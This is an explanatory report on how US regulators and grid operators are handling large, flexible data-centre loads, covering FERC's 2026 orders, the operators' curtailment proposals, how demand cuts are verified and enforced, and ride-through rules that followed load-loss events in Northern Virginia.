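PJM also has non-firm service, but only for customers that share a site with a power plant, so a data center can't qualify through flexible software alone. Orrick lists three options that PJM adopted after FERC's order of December 2025. One provides temporary non-firm service. The other two let the customer reserve a set amount of power from the grid, one on a firm basis and the other on a non-firm basis, and rely on the neighboring plant for the rest.

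Individual utilities have mostly negotiated with one large customer at a time. Key terms of Google's Indiana contract are secret, so another company could not simply ask for the same deal. The SPP and Texas rules have a great advantage over such contracts because any qualifying customer can read them.

The Texas terms are also milder than Britain's, because a PCLR keeps its guaranteed amount in normal operation, while a non-firm customer in Britain can lose its whole supply.

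### Terms and results so far

| Program | Voluntary? | Who qualifies | Effect on the wait | Limits on cuts | If the customer does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPP 90-day study | Yes | Large customers with new or planned generation | Faster study; upgrades may still take years | No extra cuts for choosing the fast study | Operator can disconnect the site |
| SPP CHILLS | Yes | Large customers, except critical ones | Service before upgrades, for up to seven years | No guaranteed maximum | Operator can disconnect the site |
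| Texas emergency cut-off | No | Certain new customers above 75 MW | None | Used during or just before blackouts | Utility can cut the supply |
| Texas PCLR | Yes | Batch Zero customers who applied by July 2026 | More power before upgrades are finished | Not below the guaranteed amount for local congestion | Penalties; possible loss of all power above the guaranteed amount |
| Silicon Valley Power pilot | Yes | Selected existing customers | No published benefit | "Limited periods"; no published maximum | No published penalty |

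None of these programs appears to have publicly connected a data center earlier in return for flexibility. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports 5.9 GW of large customers running in Texas in April 2026 and another 3.2 GW with permission to start, but all of these came through the older process. ERCOT has not finished the systems the PCLR needs, so it cannot have connected anyone above a guaranteed limit through the PCLR yet.

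SPP is the most likely to produce the first example because its CHILLS service already has federal approval. The service had been available for only about five months by early December. To show that it saved time, SPP would need to publish when a customer started service, when firm service would have been possible, and how many hours it cut the customer's supply in between.

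## The federal orders of June 2026 and the grid operators' replies

Outside SPP and Texas, a data center willing to accept power cuts generally has no standard service to apply for. In June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to offer such services or justify not doing so. All six filed proposals between 13 and 19 November, and FERC has not yet ruled on them.

### The Energy Department's proposal of October 2025

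On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a set of ideas that an agency opens for comment before it drafts a rule. The Department of Energy (2025) wanted national procedures for connecting customers larger than 20 MW, the threshold FERC already uses for large power plants.

One of the ideas was very close to the alliance's bargain, almost eleven months before the alliance launched. The advocacy group ACC (2025) explained in its comments that customers who accepted curtailment or brought their own supply would get a faster connection. Another idea, stricter than anything the alliance has asked for, was that large customers would pay for 100 percent of the network upgrades that their studies assigned to them.

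Some groups saw no need for a federal rule. Power for Tomorrow's *PFT to FERC* argued that traditionally regulated utilities and their state commissions were already connecting large customers without harming reliability or household bills. The Joint Consumer Advocates of Pennsylvania and Delaware were more open to a rule. They supported the 20 MW threshold, and also shorter studies as long as these fully accounted for costs to other customers. But they wanted states to keep their existing authority, including over connections to local distribution lines.

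In April 2026 FERC concluded that it should act, according to Husch Blackwell's *FERC Issues Show Cause Orders to All Six RTOs/ISOs*. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* reports that FERC had by then received hundreds of comments and decided that an ordinary rulemaking would be too inefficient. It instead wrote a separate order for each regional operator, so the June orders do not cover the Southeast and the parts of the West without a regional operator. White & Case notes that FERC left the rulemaking open for those areas.

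### What FERC found wrong

FERC issued the orders on 18 June 2026 under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets it investigate whether an existing tariff (a grid operator's rules and charges) is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. FERC preliminarily found that all six tariffs appeared to fall short because they lacked clear rules for serving very large customers. Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders did not themselves change any tariff. Each operator could either defend its rules or propose new ones.

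FERC strongly encouraged the operators to propose new rules under section 205 of the same law. The operators also had an incentive to do so, because FERC generally has to accept a reasonable section 205 proposal even if it would have preferred a different one. A presentation to NEPOOL, the association of companies in New England's power market, called this the "first wielder of the pen" advantage.

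In a one-page summary, FERC (2026) grouped its concerns under five headings, which in plain terms are:

1. How operators accept and study applications from large customers
2. Who pays for upgrades, and whether the public can see the costs
3. Rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant
4. New services for flexible large customers
5. Studies of power plants that would serve a data center nearby

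The order to PJM left out the third topic because FERC was already dealing with it in another case. Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the rest of the order. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new customer of at least 50 MW connected at more than 69 kilovolts. A 30 MW data center would have qualified under the Energy Department's proposal but might not under FERC's definition.

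FERC wanted each study to take no more than 60 to 90 days. To discourage speculative applications, it wanted customers to pay a non-refundable fee, make larger commitments as the study progressed, and disclose any similar pending requests. Engineers would have to consider technologies that get more capacity out of existing lines, and could call for a traditional upgrade only after explaining why these would not work.

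FERC told PJM to prepare a standard contract under which a large customer bears the financial risk of the upgrades it needs. Without such a contract, if a transmission owner spent $100 million on lines for a 400 MW data center that ended up drawing only 100 MW, other customers might pay for most of the unused capacity. FERC proposed a minimum payment based on the megawatts of transmission service the customer requested, backed by enough financial security. According to Van Ness Feldman, these payments would reduce what transmission owners collect from everyone else.

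Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order did not address how PJM divides the cost of network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). They may have meant PJM's formula for spreading the cost of large regional lines among utilities. A contract with one data center would not change that formula.

### The services FERC wanted for flexible customers

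The part of the orders about flexible customers, which covered data centers with no power plant on site, supports the alliance's argument. FERC found that existing transmission services do not account for large customers that can limit their use and so may need less transmission capacity and fewer upgrades than inflexible ones. According to Akin Gump, FERC expected better-suited services to match costs to benefits, avoid premature upgrades and connect customers sooner.

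FERC's model was the three services it had told PJM in December 2025 to create for data centers beside power plants: interim non-firm service, firm contract demand and non-firm contract demand. With firm contract demand, a 1,000 MW data center with 900 MW of generation beside it could reserve just 100 MW from the grid, in an example from Mondaq's *FERC Orders PJM to Revise Tariff to Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement*. With non-firm contract demand, PJM does not have to supply the customer when the grid has no capacity available, according to Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers*.

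For a data center without a power plant, these services could come very close to what the alliance wants. For example, a data center might need 200 MW where the network can guarantee 150 MW. If PJM allowed a customer to combine services, the data center could reserve 150 MW as firm service and take the other 50 MW as non-firm. PJM would then plan its lines for 150 MW.

FERC's orders concern the "eligible customer", typically a utility or other supplier that takes transmission service on the data center's behalf. If PJM cut that service, the utility would have to reduce supply to the right data center, under retail terms that the state controls. PJM could therefore offer a flexible service while the data center's own utility does not.

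### PJM's plan to cut data centers first

While the operators were preparing their replies, PJM was also addressing its shortage of power plants. On 13 August, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve an Interim Resource Adequacy Service. Under it, new data centers could connect without bringing new supply, but their power would be cut first when the region ran short.

Power Magazine describes where this would have fitted into PJM's emergency procedures. Operators would first run all available power plants, use demand response that customers offer for economic reasons, and cut certain non-firm transactions and services. If reserves were still too low, they would cut the new data centers before turning to the next stages of demand response and, if necessary, stronger emergency measures. Christopher Pilong, PJM's senior director of operations planning, called the data center cuts "a new step, at PJM's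 disposal, prior to impacting existing customers".

PJM had few alternatives. Its independent market monitor had asked FERC to rule that PJM could turn away large customers it could not serve reliably, but FERC denied the complaint in March 2026. RTO Insider reports that FERC found the complaint procedurally inadequate but acknowledged that the problem was serious.

On 9 October, FERC rejected most of the August plan as well. It said the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, as Howland reports. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) says FERC kept two small pieces. The decision left the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's news summary, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

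FERC reportedly based the decision on legal grounds, not on opposition to curtailment, and its June order still required PJM to offer non-firm service or explain why it should not. The title of an investor newsletter article, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), goes further than those grounds. It still makes a fair economic point, since a region that keeps adding demand eventually needs more power plants.

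Under both PJM's plan and the alliance's proposal, a data center would draw less power during a shortage and households would keep theirs. Under the alliance's proposal, a developer volunteers for these cuts to get an earlier or larger connection, and it can choose to wait for firm service instead. Under PJM's plan, a developer had to accept the cuts unless it brought new generation, and it got no faster connection in return.

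PJM's plan also took no account of how flexible a data center was. It would have cut power first to data centers without a contract for new generation, even if they could not pause any work, and exempted those that signed one, even if they could pause easily. The plan was therefore a poor way to find the customers a cut would harm least.

### What the operators filed in November

FERC gave five operators until 16 November to reply, and SPP until 20 November. PJM proposed a single one-year review for power plants and large customers, while the other filings focused on flexibility, requirements to bring new capacity, and cost transparency, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, describes when each operator would cut non-firm customers:

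| Operator | Territory | Filed | When it would cut non-firm large loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO-NE | New England | 13 November | Price above $250 per MWh |
| NYISO | New York | 16 November | Price above $200 per MWh |
| MISO | Much of the central United States | 16 November | Price above $100 per MWh |
| SPP | Parts of the central United States | 18–19 November | Price above $25 per MWh |
| PJM | All or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia | 16 November | When PJM orders it; customers have five minutes |
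| CAISO | Most of California | 16 November | No set price |

Gayed credits the four prices to an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026) cites ISO-NE's own summary of its plan, which gives the same New England figure. The prices for SPP, MISO and New York are not confirmed in this way, so they are best treated as provisional.

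#### PJM

PJM's new process, called Fast Energization, would study power plants and large customers together in 12 months, about half the time it projects under current procedures. Developers would get early screening results before deciding whether to put up money, and states would see which transmission costs data centers cause, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026).

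Twelve months is still at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested for a study. The comparison is slightly unfair to PJM, because its process also covers power plants and includes several rounds of analysis. But the process would not begin until late 2027, and the first projects would not finish it until 2029, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026).

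The interim and contract demand services would be open to any qualifying large customer, with or without a power plant beside it. According to Gayed, customers who use them must be able to reduce their demand within five minutes of PJM's call. PJM suspends their service for 120 days after one missed call and terminates it after a second. PJM's announcement does not include these terms, so they too depend on Gayed's account of the Holland & Knight analysis.

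Software can realistically meet a five-minute limit. Emerald AI's London cluster cut its power use by 40 percent in about a minute, although its Phoenix cluster ramped down over 15 minutes as planned and would have needed a faster schedule to meet the limit. On a large site, cutting power this quickly may cause trouble. A 500 MW cut in five minutes averages 100 MW per minute, five times the limit SPP places on its large customers.

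The penalties are severe. A 120-day suspension takes away the service for a third of the year. If a data center normally lost 0.5 percent of its computing output to cuts, it would lose as much in one suspension of its whole supply as in about 66 years of those cuts. The loss would be smaller if only part of its supply were non-firm.

Even a very reliable site could lose the service for good. In the EPRI model with 100 GW of new demand, data centers faced an average of 33 events a year. At that rate, a site that succeeded 99 percent of the time would have roughly a two in three chance of failing at least twice in seven years. The second failure would end its service unless PJM forgave old failures. PJM may call on customers much less often, but a lender would probably still want batteries or generators to back up the software.

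PJM's earlier arguments make it uncertain which kinds of backup would count. In an April 2026 brief about data centers beside power plants, PJM (2026) argued that when it has cut an interim customer's supply, the customer should not be able to draw on the neighboring plant either. This makes sense for a plant that normally serves the grid, because its output may be needed elsewhere if the region is short of power. It would make much less sense for a battery that the data center had bought specifically to keep running during cuts.

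The storage developer Eolian had already hired consultants to examine an earlier version of these services. *Affidavit of Andrew Levitt and Aniruddh Mohan* (2026) assessed who could use the non-firm service, what operating rules would apply, and PJM's timetable, and looked for improvements. Eligibility, operating rules and timing are still the terms that matter most to companies selling batteries to data centers.

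#### New England

ISO-NE's plan is the easiest to compare with the alliance's proposal. It covers sites of at least 50 MW and offers firm, interim and non-firm contract demand service. A customer pays a $50,000 fee and a $150,000 study deposit. It normally gets the study results in 90 days, or later if certain more complicated studies are needed.

A firm customer has to designate new generating capacity and wait for all its network upgrades. An interim customer can start earlier if it accepts cuts for up to seven years or until the upgrades are in service, whichever is longer. SPP's service, by contrast, ends after seven years even if the upgrades are late.

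ISO-NE would also leave interim and non-firm customers out of its calculation of how much generating capacity the region needs. For example, with a 15 percent reserve, a 500 MW data center would ordinarily require 575 MW of capacity, but on interim service it would require none. The data center's promise to accept cuts would therefore save the region 575 MW of capacity, as long as it keeps that promise.

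ISO-NE's *Large Loads Integration Key Project* says that data centers have not yet arrived in New England at scale. ISO-NE expects to file in 2027 the detailed rules on bringing new capacity, so developers cannot yet compare the full cost of firm service with the cost of accepting cuts to their power.

#### MISO, SPP, New York and California

MISO's filing includes a $250,000 non-refundable application fee, according to Gayed. A developer who applied in ten places would pay $2.5 million, a small sum for a campus that costs billions. MISO would also require customers to pay for their upgrades even if they never built the site, which is a stronger deterrent to speculation.

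MISO had already filed a separate plan in October for a 120-day study of customers above 200 MW. Howland (2026) reports in *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process* that a customer needs new generation in the same zone, which usually means the same state, to qualify. A data center that could only reduce its demand would not be eligible for the faster study.

SPP proposed to cap its region's contribution to a large customer's grid upgrades at $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. Any site above 50 MW would therefore face the $25 million limit, which is $50,000 per megawatt for a 500 MW data center. If the upgrades cost $100 million, the customer would presumably pay the remaining $75 million, which gives it a strong reason to look for ways to avoid the upgrades.

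New York's proposal, like New England's, has a price trigger. California's has no set price, so developers there would need to know which other conditions allow the operator to cut their supply.

### How many hours a price trigger means

In these markets, the wholesale price at each location roughly equals the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there at that time. When the whole region is running short of power plants, the price rises almost everywhere. When a transmission line into one area is full, the price rises in that area. ISO-NE's proposal uses the local price as its trigger, so it can respond to both kinds of shortage.

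To estimate the exposure, a developer counts the hours when the price is above the trigger:

Hours exposed to cuts = share of hours above the trigger × 8,760

ISO-NE says prices in its region currently exceed $250 in about 1 percent of hours, or roughly 88 hours a year. That is close to the Duke study's estimate of 85 hours for 76 GW of new demand. The 88 hours are an upper limit on full shutdowns at today's prices, because ISO-NE might cut only part of a customer's supply.

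The total does not show how long each cut would last. Many New England power plants burn gas, which becomes expensive in cold weather. A relatively inefficient plant that uses 10 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas per megawatt-hour has a fuel cost of $250 per megawatt-hour when gas reaches $25 per MMBtu. The electricity price could stay that high for a day or more, even with spare power plants available. If the 88 hours were split evenly across three cold spells, a 100 MW data center would need about 2,900 MWh of batteries to get through each one. Generators or a partial shutdown would be much cheaper.

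The number of hours can also change after the data center is built. More large customers or more expensive gas would push prices up, and inflation would lower the real value of a fixed trigger. At 3 percent a year, $250 would be worth about $203 in today's money after seven years.

SPP's reported trigger of $25 per MWh, or 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, is so low that it probably applies to a very different service. That is a cheap price for wholesale power, but not an unusual one. If SPP's price were above that level in half of all hours, a customer could face cuts for 4,380 hours a year, and no AI company would leave expensive chips idle for that long.

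A memo by counsel to NEPOOL may explain the low figure. It summarizes a July report in which SPP said it was developing a "Price Adaptive Load" service. This service could suit a customer who wants grid power only when it is cheap. A data center with its own efficient gas plant might be one, since fuel would cost about $25 per MWh if the plant used 7 MMBtu of gas per MWh at $3.50 per MMBtu. Other SPP customers could still prefer CHILLS, which has no published price trigger.

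The MISO and New York triggers cannot be ranked by price alone, because a $100 trigger in a region with cheap power may lead to fewer cuts than a $200 trigger in a region with expensive power. Past wholesale prices are public, so a developer can check how often prices at a particular location exceeded the trigger. This is an advantage over CHILLS, where the developer has to guess.

Most AI data centers would choose to keep running at any of these prices, because their chips cost far more per hour than their electricity. The trigger removes that choice, so planners can rely on it more than on customers' responses to high prices.

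### How the filings compare with the alliance's principles

Of the alliance's principles, the filings come closest to meeting the first, that a data center's obligations should be clear before it connects. PJM's five-minute requirement and ISO-NE's price trigger are specific enough for a developer to plan a data center around. PJM also filed separate rules on ride-through on the same day.

They do much less to standardize requirements across the country. A company with data centers in four regions might have to follow PJM's orders in one and watch for three different prices in the others. FERC accepted this when it let each operator design its own reply, and some variation is sensible because the regions have different shortages. Still, the alliance's software and battery companies would have to adapt their products to each market.

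The interim services offer roughly the faster connections the alliance wants, because customers can start before their upgrades are finished. The studies may be no faster for a flexible customer. ISO-NE's 90-day target applies to large customers in general, and MISO's 120-day study rewards new generation. In PJM, where the need is greatest, a flexible data center would still have to go through a process that produces its first results in 2029.

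FERC's suggested formula only partly supports the alliance's cost principle. A customer who permanently reserved 150 MW instead of 200 MW would have a minimum payment a quarter lower. A customer on interim service who eventually wanted the full 200 MW would get no reduction, which seems fair, since the utility still has to build the upgrades. But the formula does not directly credit customers for other benefits that Parker lists, such as helping the system adjust quickly to changes in supply or demand.

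Technology neutrality could become a point of conflict. ISO-NE would not let a large customer subtract its on-site generation from its demand, and Gayed says PJM would allow this only up to 50 MW. Under a strict version of the rule, a 200 MW data center with 80 MW of its own generators would count as 200 MW for planning and charges, even if it normally took only 120 MW from the grid. The operators have reason to be cautious, because the site would need that 80 MW from the grid if its generators failed. But they could still count the generators when checking whether the data center had obeyed an order to cut its grid draw, and the alliance has good reason to ask for a written commitment to do so.

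### The next decisions

In Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, Matthew Christiansen, a lawyer at Wilson Sonsini, said the grid operators' solutions were more likely to raise legal questions than the June orders themselves. The October rejection showed how easily a solution can raise such questions. PJM's November services may be safer from jurisdictional challenges because they concern transmission, which FERC regulates, and would be optional for customers. States could still object if the rules dictated how a utility must treat its retail customers.

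PJM asked FERC for a 60-day comment period, ending about 15 January 2027, and a decision within 120 days, by about 16 March. FERC ordinarily has 60 days to act on a section 205 filing, so decisions on the other proposals could come in mid-January, or later if an operator requests more time or FERC asks for more information.

ISO-NE wants to open its new application process on 1 June 2027, several months before PJM's would begin. If FERC approves both on schedule, New England will have a service for flexible data centers before many have asked to connect there, and developers in PJM will still be waiting to enter the first study.

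## Checking that the cuts happen and that sites stay connected in a disturbance

Harder reported that Sivaram's condition for a faster or larger connection is that a data center's ability to cut demand must be "verifiable and enforceable". A cut is verifiable if the utility can confirm it from its own measurements. It is enforceable if the utility can penalize failure heavily enough to deter it, or can reduce the site's power draw directly.

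Grid operators also face the opposite problem, when data centers drop off the grid without being asked. This happened in Northern Virginia in July 2024, and again on a larger scale two years later. In November 2026, PJM and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) each asked FERC to approve new rules in response.

### What to measure

The utility should measure demand where the site connects to the grid, because chip readings like those from Phoenix miss cooling and other equipment. The meter also has to record often enough to catch short violations. Suppose a site must draw no more than 150 MW during a heat wave, but draws 190 MW for half an hour and 110 MW for the next half hour. An hourly meter would record 150 MWh, an average of 150 MW, so the site would appear to comply. A meter that records every five minutes would show that the site exceeded its limit by 40 MW in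 the first half hour.

Telemetry sends these readings to the control room live, so the operator can see that a site is not responding while there is still time to cut another customer's supply. A billing meter only lets the utility prove the violation weeks later.

### A baseline or a ceiling

Demand response programs usually pay for a reduction, so someone has to estimate how much electricity the customer would otherwise have used. This estimate, called the baseline, is often the customer's average demand at the same hour on recent, similar days.

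Credited cut = baseline − metered demand

Suppose a data center plans to draw 150 MW on a hot Thursday. On the days that determine its baseline, it runs extra low-priority jobs and draws 200 MW. When the utility asks for a 50 MW cut on Thursday, the site draws the 150 MW it had already planned, and the formula credits it with a 50 MW cut it didn't make. The same thing could happen without any intent to inflate the baseline if a large training run finished on Wednesday. An AI company can change a site's demand by scheduling different jobs, so past demand is a poor guide to what the site would have used without the request.

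With a ceiling, the utility doesn't have to estimate how much power the site would otherwise have used. The contract limits the site to 150 MW whenever the utility declares an event, and the utility checks the meter against that limit. The site also gains nothing by inflating its demand on earlier days.

A ceiling also protects the line when the baseline is accurate. If the site had grown to 220 MW and cut 50 MW as promised, it would still draw 170 MW, 20 MW more than the line can carry. FERC told PJM to create contract demand services, which work like ceilings because they reflect a site's ability to limit its withdrawals from the grid, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*.

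A site can stay under a ceiling without being flexible. A half-built campus that draws 90 MW will comply with a 150 MW limit for years without cutting its demand. The utility should test the site at full demand before relying on it to make cuts, and test it again when the operator changes the site's equipment or the kind of work it runs.

The baseline problem also arises if regulators give credit for avoided upgrades. A developer that needs only 150 MW could ask for 200 MW, accept a ceiling of 150 MW, and claim credit for avoiding a line it never needed. Charging the developer for the full 200 MW, as FERC's suggested minimum payment might, would discourage this.

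### Why planners need near-certainty

In ordinary demand response, a planner can tolerate many individual failures. Suppose 50 shops each promise to cut 1 MW, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of failing. They will cut 45 MW on average, and a planner who counts on 40 MW will get less only about 1 percent of the time.

A single data center that promises to cut 50 MW, with the same 10 percent chance of failing, delivers nothing in one event out of ten. If the region is short of power plants, the operator may find the missing 50 MW elsewhere. But if the utility relied on the promise instead of building a local line, there may be no other customer or power plant in the right place to make up the difference. The operator then has to cut off the data center or its neighbors before the existing lines overload.

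A utility should ask for stronger guarantees from a site whose flexibility replaces a grid upgrade than from one that is only paid to be flexible, because it can't quickly build the line it skipped if the site doesn't cut its power use.

### Penalties, automatic disconnection and direct control

| Method | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The utility charges the site or suspends its service after a missed cut | The site can choose the cheapest way to comply | It comes after the overload |
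| Automatic disconnection | A relay opens a circuit breaker if demand stays above the ceiling for too long | It works even if the site's software fails | It can remove far more demand than necessary |
| Direct control | The grid operator sends the site a limit its equipment must follow, or opens a breaker remotely | The operator can match the cut to current conditions | It depends on secure, reliable communications |

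A fine works only if it exceeds the value of the computing. The $30,000 chip in the earlier example had to earn $680 per megawatt-hour to cover its purchase price, so if the fine were $500 per megawatt-hour, its owner would do better to ignore the utility and pay the fine.

Losing the service is a much stronger threat. In its April 2026 brief on data centers beside power plants, PJM argued that the size and pace of these connections call for non-monetary penalties as well as financial ones. The suspensions in its November proposal are one example. But a severe penalty cannot prevent an unforeseen failure, such as a software bug or a battery that does not discharge.

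Automatic disconnection covers these cases, but it can cut more load than necessary. If a 200 MW site exceeds its 150 MW ceiling and the relay controls the main breaker, the grid loses all 200 MW of load at once. The developer could avoid this by putting 50 MW of equipment behind a separate breaker, so that the relay switches off only that part.

When a site's flexibility replaces a grid upgrade, a combination of methods makes the most sense. The operator would normally send limits, and the data center's own controls would carry them out. A relay would act only if the site failed to respond, and penalties would give the owner a reason to make sure it did.

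### How 1,500 MW disappeared in July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Nearby data centers reduced their draw from the grid by about 1,500 MW, according to NERC's official *Incident Review*. The report gives the location only as the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of the eastern half of North America. Henry's *Large Load Risk* places it in Northern Virginia.

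The utility's equipment worked as designed. When a line has a short circuit, or "fault", breakers at both ends open to isolate it. They then close again automatically, because many faults, such as those from lightning, are brief. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to restore the line caused another, for a total of six in 82 seconds. During each fault, the voltage nearby dropped to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for no more than 66 milliseconds.

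Data centers have batteries or flywheels that take over instantly when the voltage drops. Battery systems usually return the site to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. Some systems that combine a flywheel with a diesel engine stay on backup power until a worker switches them back.

Most of the lasting loss had another cause, a protection setting at many of the data centers that counts disturbances and typically switches the site to backup power after three within a minute. NERC (2025) nicknamed this "3 strikes you're out". About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third voltage drop, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

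The setting makes sense for an individual building, where repeated voltage drops may be the first sign of a longer outage. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, notes that large sites choose these protections for their own reliability. But when many neighboring sites use similar settings, one damaged line can trigger them all at once.

A sudden loss of demand leaves power plants producing too much power, which raises the grid's frequency (normally 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, in North America). Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. When this happened in 2024, the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and the voltage at 7 percent above normal, and neither threatened the system. NERC was concerned mainly because planners had long prepared to lose a large power plant, but not to lose this much demand at once.

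### The larger event of July 2026

Another 1,500 MW or so dropped off in the same utility's territory in February 2025. In PJM's largest such event to date, on the morning of 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW dropped off, nearly 4 percent of the demand PJM was serving.

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives Dominion's preliminary explanation. A conductor pulled free from its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. As in 2024, the breakers isolated the fault correctly, and data centers switched to backup power during attempts to reclose the line.

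This time, the first loss of load contributed to a second. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* reports that data centers drawing 2,970 MW disconnected first, which raised the voltage. Other data centers responded to the high voltage by disconnecting another 1,099 MW. The two losses add up to more than the overall drop of 3,800 MW, possibly because some sites had reconnected before the second loss.

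PJM reduced power plants' output and brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes, while NERC allows 30. The data centers were back on grid power within half an hour. Still, the second wave is worrying because it was a small chain reaction. ESIG warns that such failures could in principle spread to power plants and other equipment and cause a widespread blackout.

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers were "too sensitive" and disconnecting too early. Wind and solar plants once had a similar problem, because their electronics were set to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019.

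The data centers had little reason to change their settings. As Power Magazine points out, a switch to backup power does not appear as a problem in a data center's own records because the computers keep running. The grid operator has to deal with the consequences.

### What NERC filed

In July 2026, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December to propose enforceable rules for data centers and similar sites, and until 1 March 2027 to submit a plan for further work. NERC filed its proposal in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

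The standards would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. Early drafts covered three subjects, which Uptime Institute (2026) lists:

- Connection requirements, studies and the data engineers need to model a site
- Operating data and communications
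- Coordination of protection settings, and monitoring of disturbances

The last two could also help with verification. An ordinary five-minute meter cannot show how a site reacted to a voltage drop lasting a twentieth of a second, so engineers need much faster recorders.

Wharton told PJM's members in August that the main gap in this first phase would be the lack of a minimum standard for ride-through. NERC expects to add one in 2027. Until then, its rules would help engineers predict which data centers might disconnect, but would not require them to stay connected.

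### What PJM filed

PJM's proposal of 16 November goes further, setting ride-through requirements for computing sites of 50 MW or more from 16 January 2027 (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). New sites would have to comply as a condition of connecting. Existing sites would have a year from that date or from the start of commercial operation, whichever is later.

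The announcement has no voltage limits, but PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), from September, proposed these:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | How long the site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | May disconnect at once |
| 110 to 120% | 1 second |
| 90 to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80 to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50 to 80% | Half a second |
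| Below 50% | A quarter of a second |

Under the draft, a site could reduce its power draw during a deep voltage drop, but would have to return to at least 90 percent of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. It could not disconnect just because it had counted several disturbances. If its equipment could not be set up without such a limit, the site would have to withstand at least six disturbances in 90 seconds.

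In the 2024 event, the voltage dropped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. These drops were within the limits, so a site that met the draft standard would have had to stay connected throughout. PJM says its proposed rules would also have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event.

Texas had already adopted similar rules, which took effect in August 2026. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) shows that Texas also allows two seconds for recovery, while a draft from MISO allows only one. Texas exempts many sites that were operating or had signed connection agreements by mid-November 2025. PJM's decision to include existing sites matters more in Virginia, where data centers in Loudoun County alone can draw about 4,200 MW.

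The 50 MW threshold leaves out smaller data centers, even when many of them are close together. In Santa Clara, for example, one fault could disconnect many small sites if they had similar protection settings.

PJM also needs to make the ride-through rules compatible with flexible connections. A data center might connect early by promising to cut its demand as soon as a particular line fails. The same failure could cause a brief voltage drop, and the September draft would then require the site to return to nearly full demand within two seconds. The draft makes an exception for emergency programs that shed demand when the grid's frequency falls too low, but not for this kind of agreed cut. A sensible rule would have the site ride through the voltage drop and then reduce its demand at a controlled rate. PJM plans to develop limits on that rate in early 2027.

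### How data center companies responded

Data center companies do not appear to have responded publicly to either November filing by early December. Data center operators and equipment makers were among those who could comment on early drafts of NERC's standards. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* that the standards passed their final industry ballot in October, but the result does not show how data center companies viewed them.

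Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, argues that the first sites built to the Texas standard, which were then about to open, prove that firm rules need not slow development. Cooper runs ON.energy, which develops power infrastructure and could gain business from such rules. The Texas sites are good evidence that developers can meet the standard, but their designers must have started well before it took effect in August, so they provide little evidence about whether it will delay later projects.

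Compliance may be harder for existing sites. Some may only need to change a setting, while others may have to replace backup equipment without interrupting service to their customers. In its September draft, PJM said it was considering extensions for existing sites, and its staff planned to work with the owners on a transition.

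## Electricity bills, local opposition and the "good citizen" claim

In the launch article, Sivaram recalls that the utility president whose complaint led to Emerald AI said utilities and communities were being asked to serve as "foot soldiers" of the AI buildout. Sivaram thought data centers could do some of that work themselves and become "good citizens of the power grid" by using less power when it is strained.

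The "good citizen" claim is that flexible data centers would hold down other customers' bills, make blackouts less likely and, as Harder reports, come to be seen by communities as assets instead of burdens. Each part needs its own evidence, because a data center could lower everyone's rates and still keep its neighbors awake with noise.

### What people told pollsters in July 2026

On the day the alliance launched, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research and the University of Chicago's energy institute published a poll of 3,424 US adults. Its sampling error was 2.2 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). The pollsters combined a randomly recruited panel with volunteers from online panels and adjusted the results for possible bias.

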